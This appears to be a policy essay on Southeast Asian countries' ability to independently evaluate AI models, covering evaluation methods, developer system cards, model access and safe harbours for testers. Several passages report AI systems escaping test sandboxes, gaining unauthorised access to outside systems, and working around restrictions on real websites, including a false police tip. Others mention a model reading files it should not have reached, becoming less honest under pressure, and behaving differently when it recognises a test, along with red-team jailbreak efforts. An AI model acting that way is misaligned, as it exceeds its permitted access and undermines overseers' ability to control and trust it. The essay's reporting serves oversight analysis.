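# Whether middle-income countries can build independent capacity to test and oversee AI systems: the case of Southeast Asia

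## What it takes to test an AI system independently

AI evaluation measures by experiment what an AI model or system can do, how safely it behaves and where it fails. An evaluator gives the model tasks, then records and scores its output. Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models, and most governments know the risks of those models mainly from what the companies publish.

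In *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way*, Chua, Tham and Okolo (2025) report that Southeast Asia's eleven countries have over 700 million people and that internet penetration was above 73 per cent in 2024. They object that the United States, China and Europe, which hold most of the computing power, talent and money, are writing the rules for AI while the region has little say. A government that ran its own tests would have more evidence to use in debates over those rules and in its decisions at home. The best way to see what such tests require is to follow one from start to finish.

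### One evaluation, step by step

In July 2026 NAAIMES, an international network of government AI testing bodies, completed its first joint guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network's members are nine countries and the European Union, and Singapore is the only member from Southeast Asia. The guide covers tests in which software grades the answers, which the network expects new evaluators to run first.

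One example is a February 2025 exercise by the network then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. AI safety institutes are state-backed bodies that test advanced models, usually without enforcement powers. In one part of the exercise, the institutes examined how two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, responded to harmful requests in ten languages. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs who did what from the published reports.

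An evaluator first has to decide what question the test should answer. INESIA, the French national institute for AI evaluation, advises settling which decision the test will inform, for whom, and which results would change what happens next. This advice appears in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The evaluator then has to turn the question into something countable. "Is this chatbot safe?" is too vague to score, but "How often does it give usable instructions for fraud when someone asks in Khmer?" is close to something an evaluator can count. NAAIMES wants evaluators to write down what they are measuring before the test, partly because this limits what anyone may claim from the score afterwards.

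Evaluators also need tasks to test the system on, and many start with a benchmark, a ready-made set of questions with a scoring rule. Some benchmarks no longer separate the leading models because they all score near the top. Others have leaked into training data, so a high score may reflect memory. Keeping the questions private guards against leaks but also stops outsiders from checking them. Even a sound benchmark can measure the wrong thing. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) gives the example of a medical documentation system, which evaluators should test on summaries of consultations rather than multiple-choice questions. The 2025 exercise used more than 6,000 translated prompts.

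The evaluator then needs access to the model. Black-box access means seeing only inputs and outputs, usually through an API, the paid online connection that developers offer to outside users. White-box access also lets the evaluator examine the model's internal workings. Both models in the 2025 exercise were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters and run them on their own machines, so the testers did not depend on a developer for continued access. The developer of a closed model decides what access each evaluator gets. Two providers selling access to the same model may serve versions with different abilities, for instance because one has compressed it, and NAAIMES recommends checking early results against published scores. Evaluators also have to record whether the model's safeguards were on or off, because refusing a task and being unable to do it can look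 the same in a table of scores.

A model can fail a task because the prompt was clumsy, so evaluators adjust wording and settings to bring out what the model can do, a process called elicitation. A common and serious mistake is to tune on the same questions that produce the reported score. The guide recommends using a handful of questions for exploration and 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and keeping 20 to 30 per cent unseen until the final run. These shares are a rule of thumb, and a very large question set needs a smaller share for tuning. Each question needs several trials, because answers vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Testers also have to keep full logs, including the model version, provider and settings, so that others can repeat the work. A model may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test, and its output may not show that it has recognised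 one. Evaluators do not yet have a fully satisfactory solution to this problem.

Scoring is easy for multiple-choice questions and hard for free text. Human graders are the most reliable option, but they are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use an automated judge, a second AI model that scores the first one's answers. Evaluators also need to check the judge against human graders on a sample. In the 2025 exercise, the judge disagreed with human reviewers more than 5 per cent of the time in six of the ten languages, including 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 18.9 per cent in Japanese. With a judge that unreliable, a difference of a few points between two models means very little. The gap between the two models tested was sometimes much larger, reaching 31 percentage points in Kiswahili.

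Testers also need enough questions to measure a model's performance precisely. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian AI Safety Institute post on the website of Canada's industry ministry (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range to expect with other questions of the same kind, runs from 74 to 89 per cent, so another model with 87 correct answers may be no better. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes about four times as many. A small team may have only 25 questions left for the final run. If the model gets 21 right, Wilson's formula, which yields the Canadian range, gives an interval of about 65 to 94 per cent.

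The last step is deciding whether the system passes, and there is less guidance on this. NAAIMES's guide does not cover interpreting results. The American draft it builds on, introduced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, has a section on analysing and reporting results, but no universal pass mark exists. The Singapore AI Safety Institute suggests naming the failures that are unacceptable however well the system does overall, and judging the rest by comparison with the system's previous version, a person doing the same job, or similar systems. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends publicly registering hypotheses and decision rules before the run. This takes little effort and makes it harder for anyone, whether developer or ministry, to change the rules after seeing the score.

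### Finding out and being able to act

Testing produces findings, but oversight also requires someone who can act on them by demanding information, ordering a repair, or keeping a product out of public services or off the market. ISED describes good reporting as a prerequisite for oversight, but reporting alone is not enough. Suppose testers in Manila establish that a popular chatbot provides working phishing scripts in Tagalog. Unless some authority can compel a change, they can only publish the result and hope that the developer responds. An authority with strong powers and no testers is hardly better placed, because it has to trust the developer's account of the problem.

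Testing also depends on whether the subject is a frontier model or a deployed system. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the best performance of its time. Tests of such models look for abilities and dangers that could carry over into any product that uses the model, such as help with cyberattacks. An audit of a deployed system examines one application in use, such as a bank's customer-service bot, and covers the model together with the bank's documents, filters and connected tools. The Singapore AI Safety Institute illustrates the difference with fabricated answers. A general model may invent a historical fact, a customer-service bot may invent a refund policy, and a more autonomous system may process the wrong refund.

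A high place on a public leaderboard is weak evidence that a bank's chatbot works well, because failures can arise in the parts of the system around the model. Auditors need people who know banking and the relevant law, realistic customer queries, and an agreement with the operator about confidential data. They also need to repeat the audit, because the system's behaviour may change as its connections and users change. However, the operator is often a local firm or ministry, which is within reach of national law in a way that a laboratory in California is not. A country could well be able to run such audits but not to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

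### What makes a test independent

Adan and colleagues, a team based mainly at the University of Oxford and the University of the Witwatersrand, set three conditions for independent evaluation. Evaluators must be free to choose their methods, interpret the results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the resources. They must be able to run the tests and repeat them. They also need enough institutional continuity to keep testing over time. A team can meet one condition but not another. For example, a team that is free to publish whatever it likes may still have to stop when its cloud credits expire.

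Two kinds of control underlie these conditions. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, what counts as harm and how to score the results. In its weaker form, a participant contributes tasks, data or languages under rules that others set. Infrastructure authority is control of the computing power, data, money and model access the test needs. Combining the two kinds of authority in different ways gives four arrangements.

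| Arrangement | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | None or partial | None | Kenya's institute wrote fraud tasks for a July 2025 joint test; others ran them and set the scoring |
| Dependent innovation | Yes | None | AfroBench, an African-led benchmark covering 64 languages, ran on Google and OpenAI credits |
| Constrained independence | Yes | Full or partial, on a tight budget | Sunbird AI in Uganda ran its own speech-recognition study on grant-funded processors |
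| Execution without design | None | Yes | The EU AI Office ran cybersecurity tests that others had designed, in the same July 2025 exercise |

The names are useful because the problems they describe have different remedies. More computing credits would keep AfroBench going a while longer, but they would do little for Kenya's position in the joint test, where it had no say in the scoring and no documented chance to run the models itself.

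Across the twelve African projects in the study, design authority alone never brought more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues concede that this result is partly true by definition, since the ability to run a test is one of their conditions for independence. They also relied on public documents, which may not record everything that happened, and could not tell whether an institute had chosen its role or had to accept it. They count a philanthropic grant as money under the evaluator's control, but a company's cloud credits as only partly so. That distinction is fair with regard to pressure from developers, but grants also run out, and all twelve projects depended on time-limited resources.

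The framework does not cover legal protection for testers or the standing that makes a government or company take their findings seriously. It is one team's scheme rather than an agreed standard. It is useful for identifying what a particular test lacks, but much less useful for ranking countries.

### Middle-income countries and middle powers

Nine of Southeast Asia's eleven countries are middle-income under the World Bank's classification, which sorts economies by gross national income per person and is revised every July. The current upper-middle-income range is $4,636 to $14,375 in 2025, according to *The World Bank has elevated Vietnam and the Philippines to upper-middle-income status* (Ang, 2026). Vietnam, at $4,970, and the Philippines, at $4,850, have just entered this group, joining Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand. Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Timor-Leste are lower-middle-income,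 according to *World Bank Economy Classification by Country* (2026), a copy of part of the July list. Singapore and Brunei were high-income on the previous list and remain so, since no country moved down this year, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026).

"Middle-income" refers only to average income. "Middle power" is a diplomatic term, with no official list, for states that have influence in world affairs but are not great powers. Canada is usually considered a middle power, and it is a high-income country. Indonesia is a middle-income country that many would also call a middle power. Timor-Leste is middle-income too, but hardly anyone would call it a middle power. For testing, a country's size may matter more than its average income. A rack of processors costs no less in Dili than in Jakarta, and a developer has more reason to respond to a government with a large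 market. Wealth does not guarantee a full part in shared work either. In the network's joint exercises, Canada has no more documented model runs than Kenya.

Whether a middle-income country can test AI independently depends on the test, the system, and whose permission is needed. A university in Hanoi with a few processors can run a public benchmark on a small open-weight model under the model's licence, without approaching the developer. To put the same questions to a closed model, it needs an account, which the developer can cancel. To study that model's internals or an unreleased version, it needs an agreement with the developer, and none of the African benchmarking projects that Adan and colleagues examined documents such access. To examine the diagnostic software in a local hospital, it needs the hospital's consent or a law that makes consent unnecessary.

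## What developers' own safety reports tell other governments

A government that cannot test a model itself has to start from the developer's self-report, which describes the tests the company ran and the risks it found. This is usually a system card, a document published with a new model. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, observe that people choosing an AI system commonly rely on such published results, partly because reading them takes no computing power. How far this reliance limits oversight depends on what the cards contain, which a Southeast Asian government can check by reading one with its own country in mind.

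### Reading a system card in Jakarta

On 1 September 2026 the American company Anthropic released one AI model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable is on general sale and has filters that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser filters and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair is 212 pages long. The company has since released newer models, including version 5.2 of the pair on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

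Anthropic's cards are among the fuller safety reports that developers publish. In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator Mowshowitz called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz also complained that Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro named tests without giving their results, and that Anthropic sometimes did the same. An official who finds gaps in the Fable 5.1 card should therefore expect larger ones in other developers' reports.

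The tests cover catastrophic risks, cyberattacks, harmful requests from users, the model's conduct as an agent with tools, its alignment (roughly, whether it acts as its developer and users intend), its possible welfare, and its general abilities. Anthropic wrote the formal thresholds itself, and they concern severe risks. A model crosses the lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon and use it. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new weapon.

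Anthropic treats the model as past the lower threshold and short of the higher one. Some of the evidence is numerical, such as the model's scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where the company considers anything above 0.80 notable. The judgement on the higher threshold depends much more on expert opinion, and the experts disagreed. Two chemists rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero on a scale from 0 to 4. An official in Jakarta can follow this reasoning but cannot apply the threshold independently.

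Anthropic uses two tiers to classify how much a model could help with cyberattacks. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known techniques, but large operations still need people. A Tier 2 model could run whole operations by itself and develop new methods of attack. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 and reports that the model is getting closer to Tier 2.

A country with an upcoming election would look most closely at the threshold for manipulation. Anthropic tested how well a version of the model without the usual safety training could plan and run a covert influence campaign. The score fell within the range the company associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appears to be so easy that it can't distinguish between strong models, and because the campaign targeted simulated people. That is a fair reading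 of a weak test, but it means Anthropic began selling the model when nobody, including the company, could say whether it had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's test for everyday harms left out Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai, Malay and Filipino. It measured how often the model avoided giving useful help with harmful requests, using prompts across 16 policy areas in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. The headline result pools these seven languages into one figure. A separate test of general knowledge covers 42 languages, but the card gives only their average, 94.0 per cent from a single run. The average would be the same if the model scored 60 per cent in one language and about 94.8 per cent in each of the others. Anthropic warns that output quality varies by language.

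The results also depend on how people reach the model. Through the API, with no standing instructions, it avoided giving harmful help on 94.67 per cent of single prompts. The figure was 99.53 per cent on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, where a system prompt gives the model safety instructions before the conversation starts. The gap was wider in longer simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. The model responded appropriately throughout 60 per cent of these (±14 points) through the API and 94 per cent (±7 points) on claude.ai. Anthropic left out the extra filters it uses in production and graded the single prompts strictly, so the API figures may overstate the danger to real users.

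The difference still matters in Indonesia, because a local company that builds a counselling app on the API has to write its own safety instructions. An official who has read the card knows to ask for them. Copying Anthropic's instructions for claude.ai would not be enough, because for eating disorders they refer users to the helpline of an American charity, the National Alliance for Eating Disorders.

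Anthropic tested its model on elections with 300 prompts that broke its rules and 300 harmless ones, based on patterns in real usage. Through the API, the model handled 99.67 per cent of the rule-breaking prompts safely and refused none of the harmless ones. The results have no breakdown by country or language, so readers cannot tell whether any of the prompts concerned Indonesia or the Philippines.

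The reports contain little raw data. For the harmful-request tests, Anthropic publishes percentages and margins of error without the full set of prompts or the model's answers. An outsider could check some claims more thoroughly than others.

| Claim about the model | Anthropic's evidence | What an outsider with an ordinary account could do |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids harmful help in 94.67 per cent of cases through the API | Unpublished prompts in seven languages | Write a similar test in Indonesian, but not repeat the original |
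| Scores 98.3 per cent for political even-handedness through the API | Open-source set of 1,350 prompt pairs, scored by a Claude model | Rerun it, replace the topics and use a different judge |
| Averages 94.0 per cent on knowledge questions in 42 languages | Global MMLU, a public benchmark | Rerun it and report each language separately |
| Cannot replace rare weapons experts | Expert panels, mostly with a version that lacks safeguards, and automated tests | Read the reasoning |
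| Does not dramatically speed up AI research | Staff experience, internal measures and some outside tests | Read the reasoning and the outside testers' summary |

Even a simple rerun of a developer's tests can measure the wrong model. On most interfaces, when its filters flag a request, Fable 5.1 passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A tester in Jakarta who asks about cyberattacks may therefore be scoring the older model. Anthropic's own cyber results come from Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off.

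### What developers leave out

Reuel and colleagues looked for such gaps across the industry. They examined 186 reports that developers issued when releasing a model, and 248 later sources, of which 211 came entirely from third parties. They scored the coverage of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who prepare data and moderate content. They also interviewed developers at companies and non-profits.

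The developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact was declining. Third parties covered bias, harmful content and performance gaps more broadly and rigorously, but only the developers could report with authority on where their data came from, what their models cost and who moderated the content. Developers said in interviews that such disclosures get low priority unless they help sell the product or satisfy a legal requirement.

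Part of the contrast may come from the method. Reuel and colleagues limited third-party research to peer-reviewed papers and leaderboards, but included blog posts and press releases from developers. This favours third parties in a comparison of rigour. A developer may also have run tests without publishing them, so a report with few results does not prove that it did little testing. The team excluded reports on developers' joint work with outside evaluators such as Britain's AISI, because these cover subjects like biosecurity. The findings therefore concern social harms and do not show that developers neglect the risks of weapons or cyberattacks.

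For a government, the distinction between information that outsiders can get by testing a model and information they must request from its developer is more useful than the overall verdict. Bias against an ethnic minority shows up in a model's answers, so a university in Kuala Lumpur can test for it without the developer's help. Prompting the model won't reveal what the developer paid its content moderators, so a ministry that wants to know has to ask. The interviews suggest that the ministry is more likely to get an answer if it is a large customer or has a law to support its request.

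*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) looks more broadly at how much companies disclose about their models, from how they are built to how they are used. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. The index suggests that these five have a reason to avoid a low score but little reason to aim for a high one. AI21 Labs rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025, which shows that a company can disclose much more if it decides to.

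These scores partly measure effort spent on the index itself, since companies that write their own transparency reports and engage with the index score considerably higher. Signatories of the European Union's code of practice for AI score slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclose more about what happens after release. This is consistent with rules encouraging disclosure, but signing is voluntary, and companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign. Governments also cannot use the index to judge whether a model is safe, because a company could describe a dangerous model in full and score well.

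### When a developer reports its own failure

A system card describes a model at release. Governments also depend on developers to report what goes wrong at other times, and several disclosures in 2026 show how this reporting works.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open AI models. That disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records it already held of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, dated 30 July, describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic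 harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The Fable 5.1 card attributes the change to such disclosures.

On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, which was marked as spam. Philadelphia's police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to October coverage in *Fortune* and *The Business Times*. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

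The case supports both sides. Anthropic disclosed an embarrassing failure that outsiders could hardly have found, since the police had only a false tip and no way of linking it to an AI test. The two months include the time before anyone at the company noticed, so the company was not concealing the failure for that whole period. But the police could do nothing about the cause until the company had found the problem and told them. If the website had belonged to the police in Surabaya, they would have depended on the company in the same way, but from outside its home country. Better testing in Indonesia would not have helped, because the model acted during the company's own work. Only prompt notification would have helped, and whether a government can require it is a legal question.

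### The argument for and against relying on self-reports

The argument that relying on developers' own safety reports limits oversight has three premises: governments can act only on what they know, developers decide what to test and publish, and their tests rarely cover the languages and uses of countries such as Indonesia and Vietnam. If all three are true, a government that depends on these reports will miss harms for which its citizens hold it responsible.

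Besides system cards, governments can learn about AI systems from public complaints, press coverage and academic research, including the many third-party studies that Reuel and colleagues collected. System cards are hardest to replace when the company holds the evidence, as with unreleased versions of a model or its behaviour in internal use. Governments need them much less to find out that a chatbot insults its users in Tagalog, for example.

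The main dispute is over the developers' control of testing. Their defenders can argue that nobody else has such deep access. Anthropic tested versions of the model from different stages of training, including some without safeguards, and examined its internal workings. It also drew on records of how its staff used the model. A newly founded institute in Hanoi could not reproduce this work, and regulators who ignored it would have less information about the model.

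Developers also publish results that embarrass them, so system cards are not pure advertising. The Fable 5.1 card reports that the model is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and that it exploited a flaw in an outside partner's test environment to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, reports that this model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared when working as an agent. That test left out the extra production safeguards.

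A developer that publishes some bad results can still choose which ones to publish. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is redacted and omits many of the measures of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic also decides when a test has stopped being useful. It did not run its older automated tests of AI research on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the best human results on many of them. It plans to drop a test on evading DNA screening, because it doubts that the scores reflect real biological success. Both decisions are defensible, but foreign governments have no part in them. The company keeps what Adan and colleagues call design authority over the evidence everyone else relies on.

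The third reply is that outsiders already check some of the claims. METR (2026), an American non-profit that tests frontier models, assessed whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It had API access for ten business days, used five tasks and took no payment. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR did not aim to verify compliance with Anthropic's thresholds, and its summary includes no assessment of the model's alignment.

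METR's earlier assessment of Mythos 5.1 was narrow and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR still suspected that Anthropic's technical staff had overestimated their productivity gain when they put it at roughly fourfold in a survey about an earlier model. Anthropic published this criticism in its own card.

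Contractors hired by Anthropic also attacked the safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. It never got a complete working attack from that model alone, but it did in four sessions with help from a second, weaker model. People without special access can also challenge the company's reasoning. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the November card, Mowshowitz (2026) accuses Anthropic of gaslighting its readers about the risk from automated research.

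Foreign government institutes such as AISI provide another check, mainly on severe risks. Indonesia can read what they publish for free, but it does not choose what they study, and a British institute has little reason to study how a model handles an Indonesian election. Outside checks therefore weaken the premise about developers' control most for risks that rich countries also worry about.

The premise holds up best for local languages and uses. Safe behaviour in the seven tested languages may well carry over to others to some extent, but the Fable 5.1 card contains no Indonesian or Vietnamese safety results that would settle the question. A developer also can't be expected to test the systems of every hospital and bank that might build on its model, but the government still needs someone to test them.

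### Where the limit is real

A middle-income country loses relatively little by relying on others to test whether a model can help with weapons or large cyberattacks. These abilities are much the same everywhere, the developers study them in depth, and outside evaluators already look at some of them. Indonesia would gain little by repeating the virology tests. Safeguards are different, because a filter that stops a request in English may miss the same request in Javanese. An official could reasonably accept Anthropic's judgement of what the model can do and still want a local test of whether the filters work.

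Local testing would not reveal failures inside the company or facts such as the origin of training data. A government needs to get that information from the developer, through a contract or a law, or through an arrangement with another government that already receives it. The July and October disclosures show that even a fairly open company can be slow to find its own failures.

The limit also applies to harms in local languages, elections and public services, but here a government can do much of the testing itself. A team in Jakarta could write 300 election prompts in Indonesian, submit them to Fable 5.1 through an ordinary account, and have local reviewers score the answers. This would show how the version on sale answers Indonesian voters, though not how the model behaves without safeguards. The team could then take the result to Anthropic, whose card has no Indonesian safety figure to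 compare it with.

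## Access to the models

A team in Jakarta can run its 300 election prompts on a model through an ordinary paid account. The team needs the developer's agreement to test the same model with its safeguards off or to learn what the next version will do. The kind of access evaluators need depends on the question, and they can lose any kind.

| Kind of access | Who grants it | How it can end |
|---|---|---|
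| Public API | The developer, or a cloud company that resells the model | The seller closes the account, the developer retires the model, or a government blocks exports |
| API with reduced safeguards | The developer, after vetting the user | The developer or its government withdraws approval |
| Pre-release access | The developer, usually by private contract | The contract runs out, or the developer does not invite the tester back |
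| White-box access to a closed model | The developer, under confidentiality terms | The contract runs out |
| Usage and incident records | The developer, or the operator of a deployed system | The company refuses to share the records or deletes them |
| Open weights | The developer, by publishing them | Nobody can recall downloaded copies, but the next model may stay closed |

### From a paid account to the company's own records

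An ordinary API account is the easiest kind of access to get. Lim explains on Amazon's cloud-computing blog how customers in Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand can use OpenAI's GPT-6 models. With an API account, evaluators can measure a model's wrong answers, refusals and bias, and how its behavior differs between English and Khmer. They can't see why the model gave an answer, or what it could have done if it had not refused. Many rigorous audits therefore need more than this black-box access, as Adan and colleagues point out.

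Testing through an API also sends the questions to the developer. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can study attacks on the model's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A ministry that spends months writing a private question set should assume that the developer could read it after the first run.

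Testing a model with reduced safeguards lets an evaluator distinguish refusal from inability. It reveals little about how well the public version protects people, so a thorough evaluator needs access to both versions. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program for reduced-safeguard access. Koh (2026) reports in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* that any organisation can apply, including those in Singapore. However, the company describes the programme as support for specific cyberdefence tasks, so an organisation approved to defend a hospital network in Kuala Lumpur may not be allowed to study how dangerous the model is.

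Pre-release access lets testers find problems while the developer can still delay the launch or strengthen the safeguards. In the weeks before Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US government, Britain's AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. They found no universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards across a wide range of requests. Pre-release tests cannot show how millions of people will use a model, and the developer may change it before or after release.

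The developer also controls the terms. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says its member firms use third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the firms to decide when that is. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the public rarely sees the contracts for such work and that developers can strongly influence its timing, scope and publication.

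With white-box access, evaluators can examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, for signs that it has recognised a test. They can also retrain a copy to check whether the model still has an ability it refuses to use. Developers have good reason to guard closed weights, because anyone who stole a copy would have the whole model. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting part of an audit team examine sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Working on-site would be easier for evaluators in San Francisco or London than for those in Vientiane.

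Even an evaluator with full access to a model would need records of its use to learn what has already happened, such as how often users ask about self-harm or which outside systems an agent has entered. Those records may miss events that nobody logged or recognised.

In October 2026, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, said that his and other governments had asked the big AI companies to report incidents in real time. *S’pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack* (Chee, 2026) links the request to an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian health database in June. Australia's prime minister disclosed the breach on 23 September. Officials from Indonesia and Brunei joined one of the meetings with the companies. Shanmugam found the companies cooperative but called the talks "a work in progress". *Anthropic works to bring frontier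 AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore* (Young and Yeo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised governments information about incidents "as quickly as we responsibly can", which would leave the company to decide what "responsibly" means.

### How much access is enough

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluation. In the summary by Adan and colleagues, evaluators need at least open-ended query access, which lets them ask the model anything, and ideally access to its internals. They also need enough computing power to explore and repeat their tests, and enough time to work thoroughly. They must control the scope, methods and presentation of results, and be open about how they reached those results.

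The Jakarta team could plausibly meet these conditions with an ordinary account, because it is testing how the version on sale answers Indonesian voters. That account would not be enough to show that the model cannot help with a weapon. AEF-1 also applies to one evaluation at a time and covers only evaluators who already have access, so it does not provide the continuity that Adan and colleagues require.

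Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to examine the whole company, including its models, computing hardware, security and decision-making. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support.

At AAL-1, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, they must have more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine company-wide risks more broadly. At AAL-4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically and organisationally feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

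An official in Manila could use the levels to judge how much to trust an audit. A favourable AAL-1 report, for instance, would not show that the company had disclosed everything relevant. The official would also need to check the audit's date, because changes to a system can make some findings misleading within days or weeks. The scheme is still a proposal, and several of its contributors work for organisations that test or certify AI and could gain from more demand for audits. Unredacted reports would go to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators, so without a contract or legal power to obtain one, the official would probably get only the public summary.

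### Testing against the terms of service

Developers' terms of service commonly forbid customers from bypassing safeguards, but testing a safeguard means trying to bypass it. Anthropic's defences include monitoring to detect and quickly shut down successful attacks. Such monitoring may not distinguish a researcher in Manila who sends hundreds of phishing requests in Tagalog from a fraudster. Adan and colleagues note that people who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats. A small team with a single account may reasonably decide to avoid the most important tests.

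One remedy is a safe harbour, which protects people who test in good faith. It has to cover both lawsuits and account closures, since a promise not to sue is little help to a researcher who has lost access. Brundage and colleagues call on policymakers and developers to create targeted safe harbours that protect only auditors who follow established best practices. Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, reports that experts at a Stanford-MIT-Princeton workshop also called for legal protection.

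Attackers may pose as researchers to claim protections meant for independent testers. Developers could reduce that risk by asking testers to register beforehand and to report dangerous flaws privately before publishing them. But if "best practices" required a certified laboratory and a lawyer, a university group in Phnom Penh that had neither would remain unprotected. National law can solve only part of the problem. Indonesia could shield its researchers from prosecution at home, but would find it harder to make a company in California reopen their accounts.

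Anthropic has since opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where outside researchers can submit possible jailbreaks, according to GovCon Wire. The programme doesn't by itself settle whether researchers may keep testing or publish their findings.

### Models for selected users only

Some of the most capable models reach the public API late or never. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the firm's index on 28 October 2026, when only selected users had access to the model. Outsiders could therefore test it only if Google had given them access.

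Anthropic has restricted access to its Mythos models since April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 50 partners to find flaws in important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet the company's security requirements. The Financial Times article *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* names 14 countries, none of them in Southeast Asia. The list is incomplete and came from one unnamed person, so the region may still have had access.

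The selection criteria were hard for a small country to meet. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In Southeast Asia, only Indonesia, the Philippines and Vietnam have populations that large, although a software supplier in a smaller country could have customers across the world. Access for finding flaws in one's own software also does not amount to permission to evaluate the model. Anthropic listed safety testers among its priorities for later expansion of access.

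Access to an American model also depends on the US government. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those on the company's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models kept working. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

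Accounts of what caused the order differ. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to get past Fable's safeguards, though the letter gave no details. Android Authority cites a report in *Wired* that the order followed a dispute over giving Mythos 5 to SK Telecom, a South Korean company. If *Wired* is right, a dispute over access for even an allied country's company could lead to a restriction on users everywhere.

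On 26 June the US government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). Four days later Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the restrictions. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

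An evaluator who tests a model once a year could have waited out those 18 days, but they would have been too long for a team testing chatbots in the two weeks before an election. Such a team would be wise to keep its tests ready to run on more than one developer's model.

### Southeast Asian agreements with developers

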